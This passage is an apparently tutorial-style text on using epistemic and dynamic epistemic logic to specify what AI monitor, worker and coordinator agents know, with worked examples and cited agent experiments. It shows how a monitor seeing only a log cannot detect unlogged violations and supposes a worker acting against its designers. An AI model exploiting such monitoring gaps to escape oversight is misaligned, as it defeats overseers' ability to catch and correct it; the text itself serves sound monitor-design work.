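# Using epistemic logic to specify and check what AI agents know about each other

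## What it means to say that an agent knows something

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge. Its formulas express statements such as "the monitor knows that the worker broke a rule" and "the worker does not know that the monitor knows". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) credits the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright with starting its formal study in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka with interpreting it through possible worlds in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Computer scientists began using it in the 1980s to reason about networks of machines, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, gave what is now the standard treatment for systems of several agents.

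Suppose the designer of a system of AI agents has one agent, the worker, do a task and another, the monitor, watch part of what the worker does. The designer wants to require that the monitor know that the worker broke a rule before it raises an alarm. A program can't check this requirement as stated in English. It needs a list of the situations that could arise, a record of what the monitor can see in each, and a definition that determines from these alone whether the monitor knows. Epistemic logic supplies the definition, and researchers already use it in *runtime verification*, the practice of checking a system while it runs. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use logical formulas to express whether an observer with a partial view can infer that a fault occurred. *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* (2026) considers several observers who each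 see something different. It proves that a certain formula about the observers' knowledge holds in the model if and only if there is a set of alarms that never sound falsely and of which at least one sounds within a fixed delay of every fault.

### Possible worlds and indistinguishability

The logging example is a small case that shows how the definitions work. The statement *f* is that a worker agent exceeded its permission, and the statement *l* is that there is an entry in a log. An entry appears only if *f* is true, and it may be missing even then. The monitor sees only the log. The worker sees whether it exceeded its permission but cannot see the log. A third agent, the coordinator, sees neither.

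A possible world is a complete way things could be, described only by the facts the model includes. The example has two such facts, whether a violation occurred and whether the log has an entry, so there are four combinations. Because the log has no false entries, there can't be an entry without a violation, which leaves three possible worlds. Two worlds are indistinguishable to an agent if it has exactly the same information in both.

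| World | *f* | *l* | Monitor cannot rule out | Worker cannot rule out | Coordinator cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | true | true | $s_1$ | $s_1, s_2$ | $s_1, s_2, s_3$ |
| $s_2$ | true | false | $s_2, s_3$ | $s_1, s_2$ | $s_1, s_2, s_3$ |
| $s_3$ | false | false | $s_2, s_3$ | $s_3$ | $s_1, s_2, s_3$ |

A set of worlds, the facts true at each, and a relation for each agent together make up a Kripke model. Write $M, s \models \varphi$ for "the statement $\varphi$ is true at world $s$ of model $M$", and $s \sim_a t$ for "agent $a$ cannot distinguish $s$ from $t$". van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give the truth condition for the knowledge operator $K_a$, which in this notation reads:

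$$M, s \models K_a\varphi \text{ if and only if } M, t \models \varphi \text{ for every } t \text{ with } s \sim_a t.$$

An agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The connectives $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and) and $\to$ (if, then) keep their usual meanings.

At $s_1$ the monitor knows *f*, although it never saw the worker do anything, because $s_1$ is the only world with an entry. At $s_2$ it does not know whether *f* is true, since it cannot rule out $s_3$. Designers have to distinguish $\neg K_m f$, "the monitor does not know that there was a violation", from $K_m \neg f$, "the monitor knows that there was none". At $s_3$ the worker has done nothing wrong, but the monitor does not know this. The coordinator never knows whether *f* is true, but it does know $l \to f$, because this holds in all three worlds.

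Because $K$ can stand in front of any formula, including one that already contains a $K$, the same table also shows what agents know about each other. The coordinator knows at every world that the worker knows whether *f* is true. At $s_1$ the monitor knows that the worker knows *f*, but the worker does not know that the monitor knows *f*, because the worker cannot rule out $s_2$, where the monitor does not know it.

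A world represents what the agents know as well as external facts. If *l* were removed from the vocabulary, $s_1$ and $s_2$ would agree on the only fact left, but the model would still need both because the monitor's knowledge differs between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a model of the same shape to represent two agents who both know $p$, one of whom does not know that the other knows. This model needs two worlds in which $p$ is true and a third in which it is false.

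### What a group knows

Three further operators describe a group $G$ of agents. The first is $E$, for "everyone knows":

$$M, s \models E_G\varphi \text{ if and only if } M, s \models K_a\varphi \text{ for every } a \text{ in } G.$$

Each member knows the statement; nothing follows about whether any member knows that the others do. The second is $D$, for distributed knowledge:

$$M, s \models D_G\varphi \text{ if and only if } M, t \models \varphi \text{ for every } t \text{ such that } s \sim_a t \text{ for all } a \text{ in } G.$$

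This is what the group would know if its members pooled their information. A world drops out of consideration as soon as a single member can rule it out. The third is $C$, for common knowledge:

$$M, s \models C_G\varphi \text{ if and only if } M, s \models E_G\varphi,\ M, s \models E_GE_G\varphi,\ M, s \models E_GE_GE_G\varphi, \ldots$$

A statement is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a more convenient test. Each possible world is drawn as a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever some member of the group cannot tell those worlds apart. A statement is common knowledge at a world if and only if it is true at every dot that can be reached from that world by following the lines.

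If the group is the monitor and the worker, and the actual world is $s_1$, both agents know *f*, so $E_G f$ holds. But a line for the worker joins $s_1$ to $s_2$, a line for the monitor joins $s_2$ to $s_3$, and *f* is false at $s_3$. So *f* is not common knowledge. It already fails at the second level, because the worker does not know that the monitor knows *f*. A worker whose violation reached the log therefore cannot assume that the monitor noticed it. Paths from $s_1$ reach every world in the model, so the pair has common knowledge only of what is true in every world, such as $l \to f$. If the coordinator joins the group, even $E_G f$ fails.

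The gap between $E$ and $C$ is familiar from ordinary life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that only she knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it is common knowledge. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor; they have learned about each other. (AI agents that communicate by messages which may go missing have no such easy way of speaking aloud, and common knowledge may then be out of their reach.)

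Now suppose the actual world is $s_2$, where there was a violation but no log entry. The monitor can rule out $s_1$ because the log is empty, and the worker can rule out $s_3$ because it knows what it did. Only $s_2$ remains, so the monitor and worker have distributed knowledge of $f \wedge \neg l$, that there was a violation and the log missed it. An auditor would probably care about this fact more than any other in the example. Neither agent knows it alone, because the monitor doesn't know there was a violation and the worker doesn't know the log is empty, so distributed knowledge is weaker than "someone knows".

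Halpern and Moses arrange these states in a hierarchy. Common knowledge implies that everyone knows the statement, which implies that someone knows it, which implies distributed knowledge of it, which implies that it is true. If processors share a single memory and their knowledge depends on its contents, the levels collapse into one. If each processor has its own memory and they communicate over a network, the levels are distinct, and each makes possible some task that the level below it does not. Halpern and Moses describe communication as movement up the hierarchy. If the worker at $s_2$ reported its violation to the monitor, the monitor would come to know $f \wedge \neg l$, which had been only distributed knowledge.

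### The S5 principles and what they assume

Sameness of information is an equivalence relation. Every world matches itself; if one world matches a second, the second matches the first; and if the second also matches a third, the first matches the third. Knowledge defined from such a relation satisfies a set of principles called S5.

| Principle | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Closure under consequence | $K_a\varphi \wedge K_a(\varphi \to \psi) \to K_a\psi$ | Nothing about the relation; it holds in every Kripke model |
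| Truth | $K_a\varphi \to \varphi$ | The agent can never rule out the actual world |
| Positive introspection | $K_a\varphi \to K_aK_a\varphi$ | If the agent cannot rule out $t$ at $s$, nor $u$ at $t$, then it cannot rule out $u$ at $s$ |
| Negative introspection | $\neg K_a\varphi \to K_a\neg K_a\varphi$ | If the agent can rule out neither $t$ nor $u$ at $s$, then it cannot rule out $u$ at $t$ |

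Closure under consequence and the rule that agents know every valid statement of the logic together make each agent a perfect reasoner. No real agent reasons perfectly, and in neural networks the failure is serious enough to need separate treatment.

An agent can know only what is true, but it can be certain of something false. To describe that kind of certainty, logicians use a separate operator for belief, for which the truth principle does not hold. Because knowledge must be true, whoever lists the worlds must include every possible one. Suppose that someone could forge log entries. Then there is a fourth world, with an entry and no violation, that the monitor cannot tell from $s_1$. With this world added, the monitor never knows *f*. A designer who left it out would have credited the monitor with knowledge it does not have, and no computation on the three-world model would have exposed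 the error.

Philosophers have argued longest over introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Timothy Williamson rejects positive introspection as a general principle, arguing that much knowledge rests on slightly inexact observation. Someone who judges bath water by hand cannot tell 40 degrees from 41, or 41 from 42, but can tell 40 from 50, so unnoticeable differences add up to a noticeable one. Hintikka accepted positive introspection but rejected negative introspection. On his account, a situation in which an agent has learned more is an alternative to its present situation, but the present situation is not an alternative to that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls negative introspection "quite controversial" because it requires an agent to have a complete overview of the possible worlds and of its own information.

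These are good objections to S5 as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "know", but they have much less force against a definition that a designer chooses for a machine. If "indistinguishable" means that the agent has the same information in both situations, then indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, whatever that information is. This holds even if the agent has a noisy sensor, because its information is the sensor's reading. Halpern and Moses show that $D$ and $C$ also obey the S5 principles. The operator $E$ does not. In the logging example, both agents in the pair know *f* at $s_1$, but at least one of them does not know that both do.

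### Adding time

The model so far describes a single moment, but conditions on protocols nearly always involve time. For example, the monitor must know *before* it acts, or *within* a certain number of steps of the violation. The standard way to add time starts with what Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls a global state, a snapshot of everything at one moment. It consists of a local state for each agent and a state of the environment, which holds whatever the local states leave out, such as messages in transit. An agent's local state is the information it has available when it chooses an action. A run is one complete possible history, which assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. The set $R$ of all runs is the system. An interpreted system is a system together with an interpretation, which specifies which basic facts are true at each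 time in each run.

A pair $(r,t)$, meaning time $t$ in run $r$, is a *point*, and points now do the work that worlds did before. Two points are indistinguishable to agent $i$ if its local state is the same at both, which we can write $r_i(t) = r'_i(t')$. The truth condition for knowledge carries over:

$$(R, r, t) \models K_i\varphi \text{ if and only if } (R, r', t') \models \varphi \text{ for every point } (r', t') \text{ of } R \text{ with } r_i(t) = r'_i(t').$$

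What an agent knows depends on the system $R$ as well as on the current run. Moses describes a run in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and it arrives one step later. If the system also contains runs in which messages are lost or delayed, Alice does not know at time 2 that her message has arrived. If every message in the system arrives in exactly one step, she does know. The run and Alice's local state are the same in both cases. The designer therefore has to specify which other runs are possible before anyone can determine what an agent knows.

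The logging example can be extended to include time. At time 1, the worker either exceeds its permission or does not. Any log entry appears at time 2, and a clean-up job empties the log at time 3. There are three runs, and *f* now means that the worker has exceeded its permission at some time so far. If all the agents have clocks, the three points at time 2 form the three-world model above.

The first of two common assumptions about local states is that every agent can tell the time. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi (2004), in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, call a system synchronous if no agent ever confuses points with different times, so that each agent always knows what time it is. Without a clock, the monitor can't distinguish an empty log at time 2 from an empty log at time 1, when an entry might still be on its way. With a clock, it can learn from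 the empty log at time 2 that no entry is coming.

The second assumption is perfect recall, which means that an agent never loses information. An agent has perfect recall if, whenever it cannot distinguish two points, it has passed through the same sequence of local states up to each of them, ignoring immediate repetitions (so $a, a, b, a, a$ becomes $a, b, a$). A monitor whose local state is only the clock and the current contents of the log does not have perfect recall. In the run with an entry, it knows *f* at time 2. At time 3 it sees an empty log, as it would have in the other two runs, so it no longer knows *f*, although *f* is still true.

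Perfect recall may require an unlimited number of local states, but a designer often needs much less. Moses points out that an agent can remember a single action of its own with one extra bit, and one bit would also let the monitor remember that it has seen an entry. Assuming perfect recall is still useful for showing that something is impossible, because if agents lack the knowledge needed for an action even when they remember everything, improving their memory will not supply it.

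### Knowledge that the designer ascribes

None of these definitions mentions thinking. Moses calls the definition of knowledge "completely external" because the designer ascribes knowledge to an agent based on the information it has. The agent may be a ten-line program that contains no notion of knowledge. His limiting case is the switch on a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is unlit. When it is on, it knows that the lamp is lit if and only if the system contains no run in which the bulb has burnt out. Similarly, the coordinator in the logging example has the same information in every world, but it still knows everything that is true in all of them.

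A monitor knows *f* when *f* follows from the information in its local state, given the set of runs. The monitor need not be aware of *f* or have worked it out. Halpern and Moses note that other definitions suit other purposes. One could require that the statement appear explicitly in the agent's storage, or that the agent be able to compute it with the resources it has. The information-based definition is the easiest of these to satisfy, so a positive result does not show that the monitor will use what it knows. A monitor that receives the entry but never parses it would satisfy $K_m f$ and still stay silent, so the designer has to establish separately that the monitor uses its information. A negative result is more conclusive, because if $K_m f$ is false, then there is a possible situation in which the worker did nothing wrong and the monitor has exactly the same information. However well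 the monitor reasons, it cannot distinguish that situation from the actual one.

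## From a rule about an action to a condition on knowledge

Designers usually write requirements as rules about actions, such as "halt the worker only if it exceeded its permission", rather than as conditions on knowledge. But the agent following the rule often cannot see the fact that the rule depends on. Moses gives the example of a bank whose cash machines may pay only customers with a sufficient balance. Suppose Alice has plenty of money in her account, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and refuses to pay her. Paying her would have done no harm, but the machine would have been in the same state if her account had been empty, so a machine that pays in that state can also pay a customer with no money. To follow the bank's rule, which mentions only balances, the machine must therefore pay only when it knows that the balance is sufficient.

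### The principle and its proof

Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions principle generalises the example. A fact $\psi$ is a *necessary condition* for an action $\alpha$ of agent $i$ in a system $R$ if $\psi$ is true at every point of $R$ where $i$ performs $\alpha$. According to the principle, if $\psi$ is a necessary condition for $\alpha$, then so is $K_i\psi$.

To prove this, suppose that agent $i$ performs $\alpha$ at $(r,t)$ without knowing $\psi$. By the definition of knowledge, $\psi$ is false at some point $(r',t')$ with $r_i(t) = r'_i(t')$. The agent's local state is the same at both points, so it also performs $\alpha$ at $(r',t')$, where $\psi$ is false. This contradicts the assumption that $\psi$ is a necessary condition for performing $\alpha$.

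This argument assumes that the local state alone determines whether the agent acts. Moses calls such actions "conscious", though the term doesn't imply a mind. A deterministic program that gets a turn at every time step satisfies the assumption. In an asynchronous system, an agent may wait any length of time for its turn, so it may get to move at one point and not at the other. An agent that chooses at random may also act differently in the same local state. Moses notes that versions of the theorem exist for asynchronous systems and nondeterministic protocols. These versions must preserve the property that the agent *could* also have acted at the other point, with $\psi$ still false, because the system then contains a run in which it does.

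The principle also assumes that the rule has no exceptions and that the agent's local state is a reliable record. If a fault can put false records into that state, the agent may be unable to know that any event took place. For such cases, Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, uses a weaker condition, that the agent knows that if it is working correctly, then $\psi$ is true.

Kuznets explains that a programmer who only writes rules about local states can satisfy the principle without having heard of it. But what the agent needs to observe can be hard to guess from the rule. In another of Moses's examples, four agents in a row each hold a number, and agent 1 must print the largest of them and nothing else. Agent 1 holds 75 and receives a message that agent 2 holds 100. Even if 100 is the largest number, agent 1 must not print it yet, because the same message could have arrived with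 agent 3 holding 150. If each agent instead passes along the larger of its own number and the one it received from the agent behind it, a single message of "100" is enough. But if agent 1 cannot rule out a fifth agent, even knowing all four numbers is not enough. Agent 1 can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose all the agents start together, forward only numbers larger than any they have sent before, and need one time step per message. If agent 1 knows that no agent is more than three steps away, then at time 3 it knows that no larger number is coming.

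### Halting the worker

In the logging example, the rule "halt the worker only if $f$" requires the monitor to know $f$ ($K_m f$) when it halts the worker. At time 2 the monitor knows $f$ only at $s_1$, where the log has an entry. At $s_2$ the worker also exceeded its permission, but the monitor sees the same empty log as at $s_3$, so it is not allowed to halt the worker. A monitor that does not remember the entry must halt the worker at time 2, before the clean-up job empties the log.

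A designer might also want the converse rule, "halt the worker whenever $f$". The monitor would then have to halt the worker at $s_2$, and therefore also at $s_3$, which breaks the original rule. No monitor that sees only the log can satisfy both rules, however capable it is.

The effect of a rule also depends on which action it restricts. Suppose the designer writes "let the worker continue only if it stayed within its permission". The monitor now needs $K_m\neg f$ to let the worker continue. It never has this knowledge, because an empty log is compatible with a violation, so it would have to stop every worker, including the innocent one at $s_3$. With the same log, the earlier rule lets some violations through instead, although the two rules sound equally cautious in English.

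### Actions that must happen in order

Many rules make one agent's action depend on another's. Suppose the coordinator may resume the work only after the monitor has cleared the worker, and the monitor may clear the worker only if $\neg f$. The monitor can never learn from the log that $\neg f$ holds, so suppose that from time 2 the monitor also has a complete record of what the worker did.

By the principle, the monitor must know $\neg f$ when it clears the worker. The coordinator, when it resumes the work, must know that the monitor has cleared the worker. Since the monitor clears the worker only when it knows $\neg f$, the coordinator must also know that the monitor knows this:

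$$K_cK_m\neg f.$$

Moses proves the general result for actions by agents $1, 2, \ldots, k$ in that order. If $\psi$ is a necessary condition for the first action, then agent $j$ can act only if $K_jK_{j-1}\cdots K_1\psi$. The theorem also requires that each agent remember having performed its own action and that $\psi$ stay true once it is true. In the example, the worker can exceed its permission only at time 1, so the truth of $\neg f$ cannot change after that. In a longer task, the worker could break the rule after the monitor had cleared it, and the coordinator would know only that the monitor had once known $\neg f$.

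The nested formula is necessary but may not be sufficient. If the coordinator found out that the monitor had received a clean record, $K_cK_m\neg f$ would be true before the monitor had cleared anything, and resuming then would violate the required order. The coordinator has to know that the clearance has happened. Moses points out that the nested formula is sufficient when every agent acts as soon as its formula becomes true.

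How could the coordinator, which sees neither the worker nor the log, come to know about the clearance? In an asynchronous system it needs a message from the monitor, possibly relayed by other agents. Nataf and Moses (2026), in *Communication Requirements for Linearizable Registers*, prove that anything with no chain of messages leading from it to a given point can be delayed as long as one likes without any agent noticing. So if no such chain leads from the clearance to the coordinator's action, there is another run in which the monitor clears the worker after the work has resumed, and every agent goes through the same local states as before. If the agents have clocks and messages arrive within known times, the passage of time can supply some of this information. (Actions that must happen at the same moment require common knowledge.)

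### Agents that choose at random

A large language model usually samples its output, so after reading the same text it may halt the worker in one run and not in another. The principle still applies, because if the model has any chance of halting the worker on an empty log, it has the same chance at $s_3$, so in some run it halts an innocent worker.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a more general version. If everything an agent may look up is the same in two worlds, then whatever its policy, it is equally likely in both to act before it asks a question. Adding a check, such as a warning in its prompt, lowers that probability by the same amount in both. They tested language-model agents with requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations fit. When the search tool returned only the first match and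 gave no sign of another, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra acted on the record they saw in 93 to 100% of runs, about as often as when only one reservation fit. When the tool also reported that there were two matches, they never did so, which places the fault in the first case with the search tool.

### Rules that allow some errors

Designers will often accept a rule that holds with high probability. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) study what an agent must believe when it acts under such a rule. They define agent $i$'s belief in $\varphi$, written $\beta_i(\varphi)$, as the probability of $\varphi$ given the agent's local state. The designer calculates this probability from the system, and it may be quite different from the confidence a language model reports.

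In their main example Alice sends Bob two messages telling him to fire, and each has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Bob fires if at least one arrives, which has probability 0.99. Before firing he sends back a "yes" or a "no", which may also get lost. Alice then fires whatever she hears. Both agents therefore fire in 99% of the runs in which Alice does, even though she sometimes fires after a "no", when she is certain that Bob won't. Her belief that Bob is firing is 1 after a "yes", 0 after a "no" and 0.99 if she hears nothing. Weighted by how often each case occurs, her beliefs average

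$$0.891\cdot 1 + 0.009\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot 0.99 = 0.99,$$

exactly the probability that Bob fires when she does. Zamir and Moses prove that this is always so under their assumptions:

$$P(\varphi \text{ holds when } i \text{ performs } \alpha \mid i \text{ performs } \alpha) = \mathbb{E}[\beta_i(\varphi) \text{ when } i \text{ performs } \alpha \mid i \text{ performs } \alpha].$$

The equation also shows how to improve the protocol. If Alice does not fire after a "no", the probability that both fire when she fires rises to about 0.999.

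Now take any rule that $\varphi$ must hold at least 99% of the time when the agent acts. Let $q$ be the probability that its belief is below 0.9 when it acts. Belief never exceeds 1, so

$$0.99 \leq \mathbb{E}[\beta_i(\varphi)] \leq 0.9q + 1\cdot(1-q) = 1 - 0.1q,$$

which gives $q \leq 0.1$. With probability at least 0.9, then, the agent's belief is at least 0.9 when it acts. The same calculation shows that its belief is at least 0.8 with probability at least 0.95. If the rule has no exceptions, belief must be 1 every time, which brings back the original principle for agents that choose at random.

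The agent's belief in $\varphi$ need not reach 0.99 every time it acts, or even often. Suppose that $\varphi$ is true with probability 0.99 and the agent always acts. In 1% of runs it gets a message that proves $\varphi$, and in the rest its belief is about 0.9899. The agent satisfies the rule even though its belief falls just short of 0.99 in 99% of runs.

These results assume that agents have clocks, that there are finitely many runs with known probabilities, and that the action happens at most once in a run. They also assume that, given the agent's local state, whether it acts is independent of whether $\varphi$ is true. The independence assumption holds if the local state determines the action, or if $\varphi$ depends only on what has happened so far. It can fail when $\varphi$ is about the future. For example, sending a message may change the probability of $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is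 about what the recipient does next.

In the logging example, relaxing the rule gains very little. Suppose that the worker exceeds its permission in 10% of runs and that the log records 90% of violations. After an empty log, the probability of a violation is about 1%. If the monitor halts on every entry and also on a fraction $h$ of empty logs, then the probability that a halt is justified is

$$\frac{0.09 + 0.01h}{0.09 + 0.91h}.$$

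This stays at or above 0.99 only if $h$ is at most about 0.001. Under a 99% rule, the monitor can halt on at most about one empty log in a thousand, so it would still miss nearly all the unlogged violations.

Even this small gain depends on knowing how often the worker breaks the rule, and there may be no such figure for a worker that might be acting against its designers. Zamir and Moses handle choices that have no probability by fixing them in advance and analysing each case separately. If the worker's choice is fixed as "no violation", every halt is wrong, so a 99% rule that must hold whatever the worker chooses is as strict as the rule without exceptions.

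### A procedure for deriving the conditions

1. List the actions that each agent can take, including letting something continue.
2. For each action, list the facts that must be true when the agent takes it.
3. Put the agent's $K$ in front of each condition. If the condition is that another agent has already acted, add the knowledge which that agent needed.
4. Ask which observation could make the formula true. If there is none, change what the agent can observe, or change the rule.

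| Action | Necessary condition | Knowledge condition | Observation that could make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor halts the worker | $f$ | $K_m f$ | A log entry |
| Monitor clears the worker | $\neg f$ | $K_m\neg f$ | A complete record of the worker's actions; the log is not enough |
| Coordinator resumes the work | The monitor has cleared the worker | $K_c(\text{cleared})$, and so $K_cK_m\neg f$ | A message that the monitor sends after clearing the worker |

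The $K$ belongs in front of the whole condition. If an action is right when either of two rules has been broken, the agent must know that at least one was broken, but it need not know which. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Shan, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to deciding how urgently to patch a security flaw. Three language models fill in a record of the flaw. A program then tries every possible value for the fields that remain unknown or in dispute, and it authorises an action only if all of them lead to the same one. In 12 test cases where the right response was to abstain, the method never authorised an action when it kept all disagreements open, but it authorised one when a majority vote settled them first. In the cases that called for a decision, it reached one 71% of the time with disagreements kept open and 83% of the time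 with the vote. The method can still authorise the wrong action if all three models agree on a false value, because the program then leaves out the actual world.

Looking for the right observation can change the design of a tool. Zhao and colleagues gave some customers in a simulated shop a namesake with the same postcode. When the lookup tool returned the namesake first, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the tool to require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. This rules out the error if the customer knows the street and tells the truth, and the older agents completed about as many tasks as they did without a namesake.

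Moses also asks designers to ensure that the agent detects what it knows, and a program outside the model can do this. In an experiment in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), a language-model agent made 4.3% of its changes to stored data before the required verification. With a check that blocked these early changes, none of 467 changes came before verification, and the agent's success rate did not fall.

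## Modelling messages with dynamic epistemic logic

A coordinator that needs $K_cK_m\neg f$ before it resumes the work will usually get this knowledge from a message. Whether a message supplies it depends on details that rules written in English tend to omit, such as whether anyone else noticed the message and whether the sender can tell that it arrived. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) adds operators to epistemic logic that describe how events such as messages change what agents know. The designer models the situation before the event and, separately, the event itself. A fixed calculation then gives the model of the situation afterwards.

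### Public announcements

In a public announcement every agent receives the same statement and sees that all the others receive it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* credits Jan Plaza with the first logic of such announcements, published in 1989. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) points out, this logic assumes that announcements are true and that all agents accept them without question. Under that assumption the update is very simple: delete the worlds where the announced statement is false and leave everything else unchanged. Write $M|\varphi$ for the model that remains and $[!\varphi]\psi$ for "after the announcement of $\varphi$, $\psi$ is true". Then

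$$M,s \models [!\varphi]\psi \text{ if and only if } M,s \models \varphi \text{ implies } M|\varphi,s \models \psi.$$

If $\varphi$ is false at $s$, nobody can truthfully announce it there, and the formula counts as true by default.

If someone announces *f* to all three agents in the logging example, the announcement removes $s_3$. *f* is true in both remaining worlds, so it is common knowledge. The worker and the coordinator still don't know whether the log has an entry.

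What agents will know after an announcement follows from what they know before it. One of the principles of the logic is

$$[!\varphi]K_a\psi \leftrightarrow (\varphi \to K_a[!\varphi]\psi).$$

If $\varphi$ is true, the agent will know $\psi$ after the announcement exactly when it already knows that $\psi$ would be true after $\varphi$ is announced. The formula $[!f]K_wK_mf$ means that the worker will know that the monitor knows *f* after *f* is announced. Applying the principle twice reduces this formula to $f \to K_w(f \to K_m(f \to f))$, which contains no announcement and is true in every model.

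The muddy children puzzle shows how much agents can learn from hearing that others are ignorant. Three children can each see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one child's forehead is muddy. He asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward, then repeats the request. Suppose that A and B are muddy, C is clean, and it is common knowledge that all three reason perfectly. The table names each world by its muddy children, so the actual world is AB.

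| Latest event | Worlds that remain | Who knows their own state at AB |
|---|---|---|
| None | none muddy, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC | Nobody |
| Father speaks | A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC | Nobody |
| Nobody steps forward | AB, AC, BC, ABC | A and B |
| A and B step forward | AB | A, B and C |

All three children can already see mud, so the father tells them nothing new about their foreheads. But before he speaks, A cannot rule out that B is the only muddy child, and in that world B would see two clean faces and might think that nobody is muddy. After he speaks, a child who is the only muddy one would know it and step forward at the first request. Nobody does, which rules out the three worlds with one muddy child. A sees mud only on B, so he can now conclude that he is muddy too, and B reasons the same way about herself. Both step forward at the second request. Nobody would have stepped forward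 then in world ABC, where all three are muddy, so C learns that she is clean.

Without the father's statement, the children would never find out their own state. In the model with all eight worlds, no child knows their own state in any of them, so "nobody knows" is true in every world and announcing it deletes none.

When nobody steps forward, the children in effect announce "none of us knows", and this makes the statement false. The simplest statement that behaves this way has the form "*p* is true and you do not know it". Suppose someone announces $f \wedge \neg K_cf$ to all the agents in the logging example. The statement is true at $s_1$ and $s_2$ but false at $s_3$, so announcing it removes $s_3$. The coordinator then knows *f*, which makes the statement false in both remaining worlds. A designer therefore cannot require that agents know whatever a truthful message contained. The requirement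 is safe for basic facts such as *f*, which always become common knowledge when someone announces them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement about knowledge is guaranteed to become common knowledge only if it is "successful", meaning that it is always true after its own announcement.

### Event models and the product update

Most messages between agents are not public. To handle them, Baltag, Moss and Solecki, in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, represent an event in the same way as a situation. An agent may be unsure which event is happening, just as it may be unsure which world is actual. An event model $\mathcal{E}$ therefore consists of

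- a finite set of events that may be happening,
- for each agent $a$, a relation $e \sim_a e'$, which means that $a$ cannot tell event $e$ from event $e'$,
- for each event $e$, a precondition $\mathrm{pre}(e)$, a formula that must be true for the event to happen.

The product update combines a model $M$ with an event model $\mathcal{E}$ into a new model $M \otimes \mathcal{E}$. Its worlds are the pairs $(s,e)$ for which $M,s \models \mathrm{pre}(e)$. The basic facts at $(s,e)$ are those at $s$, and

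$$(s,e) \sim_a (t,e') \text{ if and only if } s \sim_a t \text{ and } e \sim_a e'.$$

An agent can tell two outcomes apart if and only if it could tell apart the worlds they started from or the events that led to them. A public announcement of $\varphi$ is an event model with one event, whose precondition is $\varphi$.

### A private message

In the logging example, let the actual world be $s_1$, where the worker exceeded its permission and the log has an entry. The monitor tells the coordinator that *f* is true over a private channel. The worker knows that the channel exists but cannot tell whether the monitor has used it.

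This takes two events. In event $e$, the monitor sends its report. It reports only what it knows, so the precondition is $K_mf$. In event $n$, no message is sent. This can happen in any world, so the precondition is a formula that is always true. The monitor and the coordinator can tell $e$ from $n$, but the worker cannot.

Three worlds and two events make six pairs. $K_mf$ is true only at $s_1$, so $(s_2,e)$ and $(s_3,e)$ are eliminated, leaving four worlds.

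| World | *f* | Monitor cannot rule out | Coordinator cannot rule out | Worker cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(s_1,e)$ | true | $(s_1,e)$ | $(s_1,e)$ | $(s_1,e), (s_1,n), (s_2,n)$ |
| $(s_1,n)$ | true | $(s_1,n)$ | $(s_1,n), (s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ | $(s_1,e), (s_1,n), (s_2,n)$ |
| $(s_2,n)$ | true | $(s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ | $(s_1,n), (s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ | $(s_1,e), (s_1,n), (s_2,n)$ |
| $(s_3,n)$ | false | $(s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ | $(s_1,n), (s_2,n), (s_3,n)$ | $(s_3,n)$ |

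At $(s_1,e)$ the monitor and the coordinator can both rule out every other world, so *f* is common knowledge between them. It is not common knowledge in any group that includes the worker. The worker knows *f*, since it knows what it did, but it cannot rule out $(s_1,n)$, where the coordinator does not know *f*. An innocent worker is better informed, since at $(s_3,n)$ it knows that the monitor had nothing to report and so sent nothing.

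The precondition of $n$ also determines what the coordinator can learn when no message comes. The model currently allows the monitor to leave an entry unreported, so the coordinator learns nothing from the absence of a message. If the monitor's program reports every entry, the precondition of $n$ should be $\neg K_mf$. Then $(s_1,n)$ disappears too, and a coordinator that receives no message knows that the log is empty.

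Suppose instead that the monitor opens the log in front of the coordinator, and the worker sees them reading it but cannot see what it contains. De Haan and van de Pol (2018), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, call this a semi-private announcement. Its event model has two events, with preconditions $l$ and $\neg l$, and only the worker cannot tell them apart. The updated model has three worlds, and in all of them the worker knows that the coordinator knows whether there is an entry. After the private message, the guilty worker did not know this.

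### A message that may go missing

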